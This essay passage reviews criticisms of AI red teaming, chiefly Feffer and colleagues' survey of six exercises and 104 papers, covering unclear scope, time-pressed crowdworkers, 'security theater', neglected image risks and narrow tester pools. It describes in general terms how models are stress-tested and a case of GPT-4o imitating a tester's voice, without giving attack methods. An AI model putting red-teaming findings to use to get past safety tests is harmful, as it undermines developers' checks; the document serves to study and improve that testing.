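*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an influential critique of red teaming by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what a company should publish afterwards. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problems, but none stopped a model's release. Releasing the models may have been reasonable if the developers had fixed the problems, but outsiders often had too little information to tell whether they had.

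The study also found that time pressure can narrow red-teaming that is meant to be open-ended. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to subjects on which the model failed easily. Subjects that needed more patience may have gone untested. A category can therefore have many attacks because it was easy to attack rather than because it was important.

Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "security theater" when companies or governments offer it as the answer to every risk. They still see some value in it, since in all six cases they studied it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

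Two of their suggestions concern how developers choose categories. They want whoever plans an exercise to answer "Why was the above vulnerability prioritized over other potential vulnerabilities?" They also want reports to name the significant risks that the team knew it had not tested. OpenAI did this for weapons in a footnote to the GPT-4V system card, so outsiders can examine its reasoning. It gave no such notice when it later dropped categories from its published image tests.

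Feffer and colleagues' evidence dates from early 2024 or before. Since then, OpenAI has published its general procedure, and the EU's Code has required its signatories to record key decisions. But similar complaints have continued. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI with cybersecurity, where a red team and the organisation it attacks agree on the scope, threat model and reporting rules beforehand. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus, and a worry that some exercises are more for show than for protection. Some of the later papers cite Feffer and colleagues for these points, so they are not all independent evidence.

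Most of the important risks with images depend on context. A guess about a rash, for example, can help one patient and harm another. The survey's argument that disputed risks get too much attention therefore fits image-input models less well. Of the 104 papers surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that Feffer and colleagues think everyone would reject, such as leaking private data. If developers concentrated on undisputed harms, they would neglect much of what can go wrong with photos.

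### The reply that red teaming is one tool among several

Developers generally accept that red teaming has limits. OpenAI lists several in its white paper, and Google describes its policy tests as only one part of its work. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that red teaming doesn't always need to produce a measurement. It can serve as an "existence proof" that a fault is possible, leaving other methods to measure how common it is. A single recording of GPT-4o imitating a tester's voice was enough to show OpenAI that it had a problem.

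This is a good answer to people who expect a red team to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to complaints about which risks a company tests. Using several tools broadens the search only if they draw on different ideas of what could go wrong. If a company bases its red-teaming brief, refusal evaluations and automatic classifiers on the same content policy, all three may miss any risk the policy leaves out.

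### Who is absent

Critics most often complain that too few kinds of people take part. *Security practices in AI development* (2025), which draws on Feffer and colleagues' survey, points out that crowdworkers tend to test for the easiest faults, while the experts come mostly from universities and AI companies. OpenAI acknowledged a similar bias in its choice of testers for GPT-4. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that most employees who do this work know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), collaboration among red teamers, subject experts and users is still limited.

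Images make this problem worse because the people shown in them may have no user account through which to complain and may not be on the test team. Blind users were already testing GPT-4V through Be My Eyes, so they could object to how it treated faces. OpenAI considered the privacy of the people in the photos, but no comparable group represented them.

Subject experts have also filled some gaps in general safety tests. The medical researchers tried GPT-4V on scans, and Bellingcat's journalists used their travel photos. Both groups tested a real use of the model instead of starting from a list of forbidden content. But they did this work after release, too late to affect which risks the developer tested first.

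Several researchers want to involve such people earlier. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends recruiting testers from outside the usual settings, asking them what they consider harmful, and including more languages and tasks that combine text with images. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for red teaming by the public and notes that few people have tried it on a large scale, despite broad support.

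Inviting the public to test models raises practical problems. Testers may need training, some of the material is distressing, and companies want to keep unreleased models secret. Inviting more people also won't change much if they get half an hour each, as the crowdworkers did, or if the company has already chosen the risk categories. None of the six cases Feffer and colleagues examined combined a broad group of testers with open instructions and plenty of time, so nobody yet knows how well that would work.

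Developers could let outsiders influence the list of risks to test without giving them access to the model. *Security practices in AI development* points out that people can't ask for a missing test if they don't know which tests a company has planned. A company could publish its proposed image categories a month before testing begins, with a sentence on why it chose each one. A charity that helps stalking victims could then notice if geolocation was missing.
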